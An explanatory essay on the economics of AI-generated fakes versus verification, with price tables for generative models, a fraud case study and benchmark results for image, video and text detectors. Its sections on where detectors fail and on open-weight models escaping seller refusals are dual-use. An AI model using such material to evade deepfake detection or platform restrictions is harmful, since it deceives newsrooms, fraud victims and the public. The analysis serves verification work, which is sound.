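# The cost of making fakes and the cost of checking authenticity

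## What the two costs are

Generative AI is software that produces images, video, speech, text or computer code from a short instruction. In late 2026, Google charges developers $0.0336 for one picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from its image model Nano Banana 2.1, and half that for batch orders. If someone passes such a picture off as a news photograph, checking it costs newsrooms more than it cost to make. The visual verification team at CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster, has a core of six to eight people, and Review of Journalism's *Newsroom Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports that one check takes from a few minutes to multiple hours.

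The two costs are the cost of making a fake and the cost of checking authenticity. A fake is an item that somebody presents as something it is not. Examples include a generated photo passed off as real and a fabricated bug report passed off as a finding, but not a generated picture on a birthday card, which nobody takes for a photograph. A fake doesn't require AI. Reuters (2026) describes social media users who post real footage of an old protest as if it showed a new one somewhere else. An item is authentic if it has the origin its presenter claims.

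People understandably worry that a fake can be made for cents but takes hours to check. The comparison is loose, though, because it leaves out what both sides spent beforehand and compares an attempt at a fake, which may fail, with a completed check.

### Marginal cost, fixed cost and the choice of unit

Marginal cost is the cost of one more item or one more check. Fixed cost is what somebody must spend once before the first item or check. Google's 3.36 cents is a marginal cost. Google also paid to train the model, but it spreads that expense over all its customers, so a forger who rents the model has almost no fixed cost of his own. Checkers have a harder time renting what they need. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report on a workshop of journalists and technologists, lists specialised expertise, technical tools, databases and sometimes dedicated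 staff, which mostly the largest and best-funded media organisations can afford.

If making or checking n items has a fixed cost F and a marginal cost m per item, the average cost per item is F/n + m. A $10,000 tool adds $100 per check over 100 checks, but one cent per check over a million. High volume therefore favours software, both for making fakes and for checking authenticity. It does little to lower the average cost when a person needs an hour per video, because that hour is the marginal cost.

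Checking has a further multiplier. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that the author of a scientific paper pays to build the argument once, while each reader who wants to check it pays again. Ten newsrooms that separately check the same video likewise pay ten times, unless they trust one another's verdicts. Ma's condition for a community to keep up is that the cost of one check, multiplied by the volume of items, stays within its total capacity. Reuters gives a sense of the volume: its verification team sorts through hundreds of photos and videos a day and might publish a dozen. (That is a workload and not a rate of fakes. A news agency has many reasons to pass over a real video.)

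Writers on the subject also switch between cost per item, which price lists give, and cost per successful deception, which is the forger's total spending divided by the number of times the fake deceives someone. If each attempt costs m and a share s of attempts succeeds, a success costs m/s. A thousand of Google's images cost $33.60, so a forger who fools a newsroom with one in a thousand has spent $33.60 on that success, plus the labour of posting them all. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, describes attackers who generate thousands of variants and test which ones work best, but he reports no measured success rate, and without one nobody can convert a price list into a cost per deception.

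For checkers, the matching unit is cost per correct verdict. A $20 check that reaches the right answer four times in five costs $25 per correct verdict. Some checks produce no verdict. CBC's team examined a video that supposedly showed North Korean soldiers in Russian uniforms preparing to fight in Ukraine. The picture was poor, the speech might have been Korean, and the scene was inside a building with no landmarks. The team thought the video might well be authentic but could not confirm it. Wrong verdicts add further costs. In October 2025, CBC broadcast AI-generated aerial "footage" of Hurricane Melissa and later had to issue corrections.

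The right unit of cost depends on the question. Cost per item made and cost per item checked are the figures to compare if the concern is that checkers will receive more items than they can handle. Working out whether fraud is profitable requires the cost per successful deception and the amount each success earns.

### Authenticity and validity

The question "Is this real?" can be about whether an item is authentic or whether it is valid, meaning that its content is correct, whoever or whatever made it.

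Schellmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. Investigators could establish that a camera took the picture at that school on the day in question and still not know whether the metal came from an Iranian missile. If it did not, the photograph might be authentic, but the claim it supports would be false. Reporters at *The New York Times* had to rely on experts who could identify where the fragment came from. A fake picture can also show something that really happened. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, social media users circulated AI-generated pictures of him in handcuffs.

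Authenticity and validity take different amounts of work to check. Ma defines a scientific paper's validity as whether its evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning support its claims, and argues that validity is often especially laborious to check because a reviewer has to trace a long chain of reasoning that prose tends to hide. A reliable record that a given camera took a given picture could make authenticity very easy to check without reducing the work of checking validity.

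Writers name these checks inconsistently. Schellmann and colleagues call the first kind "authentication" and the second "verification", while others use "verification" for both. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a "cost to verify" that rises with an expert's wage and with the delay before an outcome is known. This is mostly the cost of checking whether an AI system did its work properly, which is a question of validity.

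### Three ways of checking

A checker can inspect the content, test the substance or consult a record of origin.

Inspecting the content means looking for evidence inside the item, such as the wrong number of fingers, warped faces, illegible lettering, or objects that melt into each other. A detector, software that judges from an item's content alone whether AI made it, automates this approach. Inspection needs only the file, so it is usually the cheapest place to start, but the evidence keeps disappearing. David Michael Lamb of CBC's team told the Review of Journalism that signs his colleagues relied on a year earlier no longer work.

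Testing the substance means checking the claim against the world, which can bypass the question of authenticity. In December 2025, after a small earthquake, a photograph that appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, northwest England, spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected the structure, and 32 services ran late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The rail minister, Lord Hendy, said in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) that Network Rail treated the picture like an unconfirmed call from a member of the public. It sent staff to look and also consulted driver reports, CCTV, structural monitoring and digital analytics. Once the inspectors had found the bridge sound, trains could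 run regardless of how the picture was made. Much of the cost fell on people waiting for trains, so counting only the checkers' wages would understate it.

Consulting a record of origin means asking where the item came from. Journalists do this by hand when they trace the person who filmed a video, confirm that person's identity and ask about the circumstances. They also read the metadata, the information a device stores in a file about when, where and on what equipment it was made. Provenance is the record of an item's origin and later history, and cryptographic signatures can protect it against tampering. At present, this record is often missing. Schellmann and colleagues note that social media platforms regularly strip metadata from uploads.

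In practice, newsrooms combine all of these methods. Reuters journalists look for the photographer, compare a video with weather reports, satellite images and street views, and run it through several detectors, but the detectors sometimes leave them without a firm conclusion. Lamb says that CBC has come to rely more on sources as visual cues fade. Schellmann and colleagues expect testing the substance of a claim to become slower too, because a forger can now fabricate the website, the document or the voice on the phone that a reporter would have used to check it, and each of those then needs its own check.

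### How often a check is wrong

Three numbers describe the errors. Recall is the share of fakes that a check catches. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags as fake. The base rate is the share of fakes among all the items examined, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the check.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 items, of which 10 are fakes, and uses a check with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

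| | Flagged as fake | Passed as genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Genuine items | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| Total | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

The check catches nine of the ten fakes, and yet most of the items it flags are genuine. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Here that is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%. If half the items were fakes, the figure for the same check would be about 95%.

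This is also why a single "accuracy" figure isn't very useful. The check in the table gives the right answer on roughly 950 of the 1,000 items. Calling every item genuine would give the right answer on 990 but would never catch a fake.

These errors raise the cost of each correct verdict. If the newsroom sends every flag to a person, it pays for about 59 human checks to confirm nine fakes, or between six and seven checks per fake, and still misses the tenth. At a lower base rate, each confirmed fake costs more. Checkers seldom know their base rate with confidence, so these costs are hard to predict from a detector's test scores alone.

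### Effort as a filter

Before generative AI, the difficulty of making convincing fakes spared checkers some of the filtering. Writing a plausible scientific paper took expertise, labour and time, and Ma argues that these demands kept out many unreliable papers before any reviewer saw them. Ferrara similarly argues that in courts, banks and elections, a document or a familiar voice counted as proof partly because it was hard to fabricate.

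The economic theory of costly signals goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. An observer can learn something from a costly act when the act is less costly or more beneficial for people who have the quality the observer is looking for. For example, any applicant could write a careful job application, but only well-suited applicants find it worth the effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the idea on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post coding jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better on that score raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. The score also predicted whether the worker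 would finish the job. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and the score stopped predicting completion. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market with no written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

The effects in the real market look milder. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site around April 2023, when it gave some members a one-click tool for writing proposals. The correlation between tailoring and employer callbacks fell by 52%. It fell even for proposals written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart from the others. Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages, but their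 data end about five months after the launch and they call that result preliminary.

Few of these proposals were fakes in any strong sense, but the employers still lost an easy way of sorting applicants, which worked only while good writing took effort. They have shifted from inspecting proposals to checking applicants' reputations, which may well favour established workers over newcomers who have no record yet.

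### Brandolini's law

The argument began informally with a remark that the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted on Twitter in January 2013. He wrote that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, or about ten times as much. The remark became known as Brandolini's law. Williamson (2016), in *Take the time and effort to correct misinformation*, told fellow scientists that most of those who had tried to engage with pseudoscientists online would recognise the law.

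Brandolini did not measure the ten-to-one ratio in his law. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* calls the law a general observation rather than an empirical fact and offers a more cautious version, that nonsense often takes more energy to refute than to create. Individual cases can be far from ten to one. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, said in 2021 that he had spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that took 15 minutes to make. With eight-hour days, that is a ratio of almost a hundred to one.

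In other cases, a false claim takes less work to refute than to produce. A 2019 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *bullshit asymmetry principle*, discusses a reader's example. Mathematicians can quickly dismiss an obviously wrong proof of a famous problem, though it may have taken its author far longer to write. The post adds the example of the food researcher Brian Wansink, who spent decades building a body of work that critics discredited with much less effort. Another reader suspected a biased sample, since most nonsense convinces nobody and needs no refutation, so people remember the cases that are hard to dispel.

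The law also concerns a different task from the one a newsroom faces with a suspect photograph. Refuting a claim includes persuading people who already believe it. One commenter on the Wansink affair wrote that the errors were easy to spot and that much of the energy went into getting powerful people to act. A newsroom only has to reach a verdict, which is less work. How much less depends on which verdict the item deserves. A mathematician can reject a proof at the first false step but has to check every step to accept it.

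## What it costs to make a fake

Generative AI replaces much of the labour of making a fake with computing time, which companies sell at published prices.

### Current prices

Most sellers of AI models charge by the token. A text token is a fragment about four characters long, so 1,000 tokens make roughly 700 words. The table shows the cost of five kinds of item, calculated from list prices at the start of December 2026 in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For the small code change, a model reads 20,000 tokens of existing code and writes 2,000.

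| Item | Seller | Model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 1,000 tokens | OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.0005 |
| Text, 1,000 tokens | Google Cloud | Gemini 4 Argon | $0.02 |
| Text, 1,000 tokens | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.04 |
| Text, 1,000 tokens | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.04 |
| Image, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | Google Cloud | Nano Banana 2.1 | $0.034 |
| Image, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | Google Cloud | Nano Banana Pro | $0.134 |
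| Speech, one minute | Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | $0.009, rising to $0.018 in January |
| Speech, one minute | Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | $0.0135, rising to $0.027 in January |
| Video with sound, 5 seconds at 720p | Google Cloud | Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.25 |
| Video with sound, 5 seconds at 720p | Google Cloud | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.35 |
| Video with sound, 5 seconds at 720p | Google Cloud | Veo 3.1 | $2.00 |
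| Small code change | OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.003 |
| Small code change | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.24 |

Only the most expensive video costs more than a dollar, but the same length of text can cost 80 times as much from one model as from another. The cheapest model is probably good enough for a fake product review, but a fake bug report that has to convince an engineer may need a frontier model, one of the most capable on sale.

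The text prices also leave out the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which Google Cloud bills at the same rate as the answer. At $40 per million tokens, a 1,000-token article costs 24 cents instead of four if the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Fixed clip lengths can add a smaller amount to the cost of video. According to The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half*, that model makes clips of four, six or eight seconds, so someone who wants five seconds has to buy six, for 30 cents.

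The price also depends on how soon the forger needs the output. For its Gemini 4 text models and its current image models, Google Cloud charges half price for work that can wait and 80% extra for priority. A forger filling a website with articles can take the discount, but one answering a victim's questions in a live conversation can't. In August 2026, Google also let developers use several text models and a speech model for free within limits, but not its image or video models.

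### From computing time to price

Training a model is a fixed cost. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), an economic study of the market for language models, puts it at between $1 million and $400 million. Each fake then takes time on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. A language model repeats its computation for every token it produces, so a longer text takes more computing.

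Google also counts other media in tokens. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is 1,120 tokens, a second of speech is 25, and a second of 720p video from Gemini Omni is 5,792. Five seconds of that video is 28,960 tokens, which cost the 35 cents shown in the table at $12 per million.

A list price includes the seller's margin and may recover some of the training expense, so it doesn't directly show the seller's cost. Across 18 models, Du found that a 1% higher training cost was associated with a price about 0.43% higher. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and the result isn't significant at the 5% level when Du uses more robust standard errors.

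Forgers can avoid the seller's margin by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used generated videos of public speakers to test detectors and human viewers, and reports how long each open-weight model took on a single H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The finished clips are silent, five seconds long and in 720p.

Rental rates for an H200 vary with the provider and the contract, so the table below uses an assumed round figure of $3 an hour. Its last column gives the rental rate at which a clip would cost 18 cents, the price of a silent six-second clip from Veo 3.1 Lite.

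| Open-weight model | GPU time per clip | Cost at $3 an hour | Rate that matches Veo 3.1 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 33 minutes | $1.65 | $0.33 an hour |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 12 minutes | $0.60 | $0.90 an hour |
| LTX 2.3 (distilled) | 3 minutes | $0.15 | $3.60 an hour |

At that rate, running the model oneself saves money only with LTX 2.3, and then only three cents a clip. The better reason for a forger to do it is control, because a seller can refuse a request, keep records of the customer or withdraw the product, while nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's *Sora 2* describes one withdrawn product, a video model that cost $0.10 a second until the company shut it down on 24 September 2026 with no direct replacement.

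### How fast prices fall at constant quality

List prices from different years are hard to compare because the models also improve, so researchers compare the cost of reaching the same score on a fixed test, or benchmark.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used six benchmarks to measure how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance falls. It took a well-known model's score and looked for the cheapest later model that could match it. In March 2023, achieving GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 could beat that score for $0.12. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

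Those figures probably overstate how fast the amount users pay is falling. They measure the price of a token, and newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question. Epoch AI said in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that its earlier estimate wasn't ideal evidence for this reason, and because developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks. It now puts the decline at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. One of its examples counts tokens as well as their price. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Each token cost more in December, so the bill fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to roughly fivefold in a year.

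Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a similar range with more data. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, for April 2024 to November 2025, which gave the cost of the whole test. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t,

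where s is the share of questions a model gets right and t is time in years. If the score stays the same, the price falls each year by a factor of e^(−β₂). The estimate was 5.3 for the PhD-level science questions, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7 for competition mathematics. For software engineering it was 4.7, but from only 13 data points, and the interval is wide enough to include no decline at all. Prices also fell unevenly within a benchmark. Among models with the highest science scores the annual factor was 31, and among those with the lowest it was 1.7.

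Prices appear to fall much more slowly in Du's estimates. Du sorted 62 historical model prices into economy, mid-tier and flagship groups and fitted an exponential decline curve to each. Economy prices halved every 1.10 years and mid-tier prices every 1.55 years, or fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Flagship prices showed no clear trend. The curves fit loosely, explaining 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in mid-tier and 3% in flagship.

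These findings differ mostly because the studies measure different things. Du tracks what a customer pays for a model in a given market tier, where quality improves from year to year, while Gundlach and colleagues track the price of getting the same result. Du's method also limits the decline it can find, because it sorts models into tiers partly by price, so a flagship that becomes cheap enough drops into another tier.

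The price of matching last year's quality matters more to a forger, as long as that quality still deceives people. In all the studies, software accounts for most of the decline in this price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut it by a factor of about three each year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and, by looking only at open-weight models, much of the effect of competition between sellers. When these improvements reach a model that anyone can download, a forger can benefit without buying a new chip.

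These estimates all concern language models, and none measures how well an output deceives people. No comparable study covers video, but the timings in *DF26* allow a rough check. Wan 2.2 came out in July 2025 and LTX 2.3 in March 2026. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave them similar Elo ratings for picture quality (1,106 and 1,120). LTX 2.3 needs a tenth of the GPU time or less, so the cost of a clip at that quality fell about elevenfold in eight months. This estimate compares only two models, and Shykula and colleagues timed a faster, distilled version of LTX 2.3, which may not be the version that earned the rating.

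### Newer models can cost more

Prices can rise for people who always buy the latest version. In Google's economy line, Flash-Lite, a million tokens of output cost $0.40 in generation 2.5, $1.50 in generation 3.1 and $2.50 in generation 3.5. At the top of the range, the same output costs $10 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, $12 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $20 with Gemini 4 Argon. A promotion kept Argon's price at $10 until the end of November.

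The other large sellers have both raised and lowered their prices. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol cost $20 at a promotional rate. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra at $40. Anthropic charges $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, down from $50 for Fable 5.1.

The best available result can become more expensive even when the price per token falls, because frontier models use so many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

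A forger has to pay frontier prices only if older models stop working, for example because checkers learn to recognise their output. That could happen, but image prices suggest that upgrading wouldn't cost much, since newer models make better pictures for about the same few cents. Google Cloud still lists Imagen 2 at $0.02 a picture and Imagen 4 at $0.04, and the much newer Nano Banana 2.1 costs $0.034.

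Generating pictures is already so cheap that further price cuts would hardly change what a forger can afford. A 90% cut would save about $30 on a thousand pictures, compared with $1,800 on a thousand five-second video clips from Veo 3.1, which cost $2,000.

### What the price list leaves out

Some outputs are unusable, and a forger who keeps only one clip in ten pays ten times the list price for it. The share discarded depends on the task and may be low for simple videos. Shykula and colleagues used three open-weight models, each of which made two clips for each of 271 source videos, one from a text description and one from a still frame. At their stated times, one attempt at each of the 1,626 clips would take about 434 GPU-hours. They report about 440, which leaves little room for discarded attempts, although viewers recognised only about half of the study's fakes. A longer scene with several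 people and synchronised speech would presumably need more tries.

An impersonator also needs material from the target. A single picture can be enough to fake a face, since the models in *DF26* produced their image-to-video clips from the first frame of a real recording. Both of Google's current speech models can replicate a voice at the ordinary price per token. The impersonator still has to find a recording of the voice, which is easy if the target is a politician but may take some research if the target is a company's accountant.

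Commercial models are also easy to access. Shykula and colleagues used four commercial video generators through one paid platform, Higgsfield, and the providers rejected six of about 800 requests. This is weak evidence of how often a forger would be refused, since the researchers requested only casual addresses and studio interviews. They left out official statements because of the platform's restrictions. Someone who wants a fake video of a minister at a podium may have to use an open-weight model or spend time getting around those restrictions.

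Then somebody has to deliver the fake. Posting it widely takes accounts that a platform won't immediately remove, and a fraud often needs a person to keep the victim talking. AI is starting to replace the cost of that labour with another computing cost. OpenAI's voice model GPT-Live costs $0.05 a minute while active, or $3 an hour, plus the charge for the text model behind it. A live avatar costs more. Google Cloud charges $1 per million tokens and counts 6,192 tokens for each second the avatar speaks, so an hour of speaking costs about $22 before the charge for sound, which is more than a human operator would cost in many countries.

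Fraudsters must then collect the money without being caught, usually through bank accounts in other people's names. Unlike the cost of generating fakes, which grows with the number of attempts, the cost of cashing out grows with the amount stolen. Suppose a gang makes 1,000 automated two-minute calls. At GPT-Live's rate, the voice costs $100. If one call brings in $5,000 and the account suppliers keep a fifth, they receive $1,000, ten times the cost of the voice.

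Generating the fake can be a small part of the cost of a large fraud. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million to five bank accounts. The fraudsters' spending is not public, but at current prices an hour of video from Veo 3.1, at $0.40 a second, costs $1,440. If the suppliers of the five accounts took only 1% of the money, they received about $250,000, more than 170 times as much.

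Costs are divided differently for fakes that bring in no money directly, such as planted articles or fabricated bug reports. Generating ten thousand 1,000-token articles costs $5 in total with GPT-6 Luna and $400 with GPT-6.2 Astra, before any charge for reasoning. Their author has no proceeds to launder, so the main remaining expense is likely to be the accounts and websites used to publish them.

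## What automated detectors cost and how well they work

A detector reads a file and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is that AI made the contents. It works in seconds and needs no staff, so it is an obvious tool to use against fakes that cost cents to make. But the score doesn't establish whether an item is authentic. Even a perfect detector would flag a harmless AI-generated birthday card and pass real footage with a false caption.

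### How a detector learns

Developers train most detectors on examples. They collect genuine items and AI-made ones, label each, and adjust a neural network until its scores separate the two groups. They rarely start from nothing. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe the image detector of their company, BitMind, which combines four large networks that had already learned to represent pictures for other purposes. Each network produces one number for "fake" and one for "real". The system takes a weighted average of each, and if the averages are a for fake and b for real, the score is

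e^a / (e^a + e^b).

The network learns on its own whatever distinguishes the real images from the fakes in its training set, which is mostly traces left by the generators. Many image generators enlarge a picture in steps, which leaves regular patterns in the fine detail. Face-swapping programs leave different traces because they replace only part of a real image. A network can also learn incidental differences between the two groups. Miyachi and Uys point to GenImage, a set of millions of pictures on which detectors scored very well, partly because its real and generated images differed in compression and resolution.

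A detector trained this way loses accuracy when a new generator comes out, because that generator's traces may not resemble anything in the training set. Compression and resizing, which social media platforms routinely apply to uploads, reduce accuracy even with familiar generators because they discard the fine detail that holds much of the evidence. On one benchmark, BitMind's detector had an AUROC of 93.6% on the original images, 85.5% after JPEG compression and 79.9% after shrinking.

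Partial edits make detection even harder. If a phone's AI tool changes one corner of a real photograph, most of the picture is still genuine, which lowers the detector's score for how likely the image is to be fake. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of image detectors, describes such edits as the hardest kind of fake in its collection.

Some text detectors are language models trained further on writing labelled as human or AI. Others, such as the open-source Binoculars, need no labelled examples. They measure how predictable the text is to language models, since AI writing tends to be more predictable than a person's. People can now also give the text to a general-purpose model and ask who wrote it.

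### Good rankings, bad verdicts

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine item, so it measures only the order of the scores. Labeling an item as fake or genuine also requires a threshold, the score above which an item counts as fake. Many products set it to 0.5 by default.

A detector can have an AUROC of 100% and still miss every fake at a threshold of 0.5. This happens if, for example, it scores every genuine photograph below 0.1 and every fake between 0.2 and 0.4. Two commercial detectors came close to this in tests by Deshmukh and colleagues. At the 0.5 threshold, Hive's detector caught only 30% of the fakes despite an AUROC of 90.0%, and TruthScan's caught 35% despite an AUROC of 92.3%. Neither flagged a genuine image.

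A customer could lower the threshold to catch more fakes. Choosing a better threshold requires a set of items whose origin the customer already knows and that resemble the items to be checked later. Assembling that set is a fixed cost that doesn't appear on any price list. The customer may have to repeat this work when the vendor updates the model.

Changing a detector's threshold doesn't help if the detector can't rank most fakes above nearly all genuine items. Such a detector can still have a fairly high AUROC, because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all genuine items. BitMind's video detector has an AUROC of 82.2% on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes and real media that circulated in 2024. But Miyachi and Uys report that it catches only 24% of the fakes when the threshold is set to flag 1% of genuine videos.

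### Images

VendorBench-100, published in July 2026, compares 36 systems on the same 100 images, of which 79 are fake and 21 genuine. Five of the systems are commercial detectors, seven are general-purpose AI models and 24 are free open-source detectors. Deshmukh and colleagues deliberately picked difficult images, including face swaps on real selfies, stills from video generators and AI edits of real photographs. Most of the images are also small, with 78 measuring no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The table shows all the commercial detectors, the two best general-purpose models and the open-source detector with the highest AUROC.

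| System | Type | AUROC | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 97.9% | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 89.0% | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 92.3% | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | Commercial | 90.0% | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 70.2% | 25% | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini | General model | 70.0% | 52% | 1 of 21 |
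| Claude Opus 4.8 | General model | 79.1% | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| DRCT | Open source | 86.6% | 35% | 2 of 21 |

Only Neural Defend and Reality Defender caught more than 80% of the fakes without flagging a large share of the genuine images. Some others caught nearly all the fakes, but only because they flagged nearly every image. The general model GLM-5.2 classified 71% of the images correctly but flagged all 21 genuine ones as fake.

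With only 21 genuine images, the sample is too small to measure false positive rates precisely. Flagging one more image raises a detector's rate by almost five percentage points, and a detector that flags none of the 21 could still wrongly flag up to about 13% of similar genuine images, at 95% confidence. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each system once and calculated no confidence intervals. The study gives good reason to doubt a vendor's advertised accuracy, but it can't establish that Neural Defend would do as well on a newsroom's images.

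Speed had little to do with quality. Neural Defend answered in 0.175 seconds on average, and Reality Defender took 21.9 seconds.

Checking an image can cost about as much as generating one, or several times more. *Pangram pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) compares the price lists of five companies that sell AI detectors. One of them, Winston AI, charges 300 credits per image, or about three cents on its $10-a-month annual plan. Pangram, best known for detecting AI text, includes 100 image scans in its $20 monthly plan and 500 in a plan that costs $45 a month if the customer pays for a year. A customer who used every scan, and used the plans only for images, would pay 20 cents a scan on the first plan and nine cents on the second. Google's image generator, for comparison, costs 3.4 cents a picture. VendorBench-100 did not include Winston or Pangram, so their accuracy on its difficult images is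 unknown.

### Video

The most recent test of video detectors is *DF26*, which Shykula and colleagues published in September 2026. It has 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 clips generated by seven video models. Nine published detectors had AUROCs between 44.0% and 69.7% on these clips, where guessing would give 50%.

All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos in which software had altered real faces, mostly by swapping them. On a newer collection of similar face manipulations, they had AUROCs between 75.6% and 94.3%. The clips in DF26 are entirely synthetic, so they have no swapped face to detect. Shykula and colleagues tested no commercial services, so their DF26 result mostly shows the limits of old training data and is little evidence of how well the best commercial detectors work.

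Several scores were far below 50%, which means the detector tended to rate the fakes as more likely to be real than the real clips. A detector called Effort had an AUROC of 13.6% on videos from Grok Imagine, a commercial generator. Reversing its verdicts would improve that result but worsen others, such as its 68.8% on text-prompted clips from the open-weight model HunyuanVideo 1.5. A checker who doesn't know which generator made a video therefore can't know whether to reverse the verdict.

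People did little better than the detectors. In 232 sessions, volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, each judged 30 short, silent clips from DF26 and two older collections. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips in DF26 but only 52.6% of the fakes. On the older collections they recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes, and their accuracy on real clips was about the same as on DF26, so the newer fakes were harder to recognise. A viewer with sound, more time and some idea of who was speaking might do better.

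People and detectors seem to use different evidence. Viewers caught only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had made from a still photograph, and they wrongly called 24.0% of real clips fake, so they could barely tell the two apart. Three of the detectors had AUROCs of about 80% or more on the same LTX clips. Viewers caught 76.5% of Grok Imagine's fakes, but eight of the nine detectors had AUROCs below 50% on them. A newsroom that uses both people and software may therefore catch fakes that either would miss alone.

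On the earlier generation of fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the best commercial AUROC was 90% for images and 79% for video, according to Miyachi and Uys, whose own detector later reached 91.5% and 82.2%. They sell the detector they were evaluating, but they made their test code public and reported the poor 24% recall themselves. The fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are now two years old, and no comparable test has measured commercial video detectors against the generators in DF26.

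Adi's price comparison covers text and images but not sound or video, though the cost of a video check can be roughly estimated from the computing it needs. The frame-by-frame detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested examine 32 frames of a clip, and a modern data-centre GPU should be able to do that in a few seconds. At $3 an hour, the rental rate assumed earlier for generating videos, even ten seconds would cost less than a cent. A commercial service would charge more. If it billed each of the 32 frames at Winston's three cents an image, one clip would cost 96 cents.

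### Text

Text detection is far more reliable. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (1 December 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave general-purpose language models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. The models had no web access, tools or samples of the author's other writing. Ten of the models judged about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The study compared them with Pangram 4.1, a purpose-built commercial detector.

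| Checker | Fully AI-written texts caught | Human English texts flagged | Cost per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0% | $376 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 0.01% | $93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 0.10% | $55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0.10% | $27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93% | 2.15% | about $2 |

The false positive rates come from 9,687 English texts that people had certainly or almost certainly written. Pangram flagged none of them and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. That difference is too small to show which has the lower rate, and Pangram's true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. The cheapest model in the table flagged about 200, which would make it risky for a university that uses flags to open misconduct cases.

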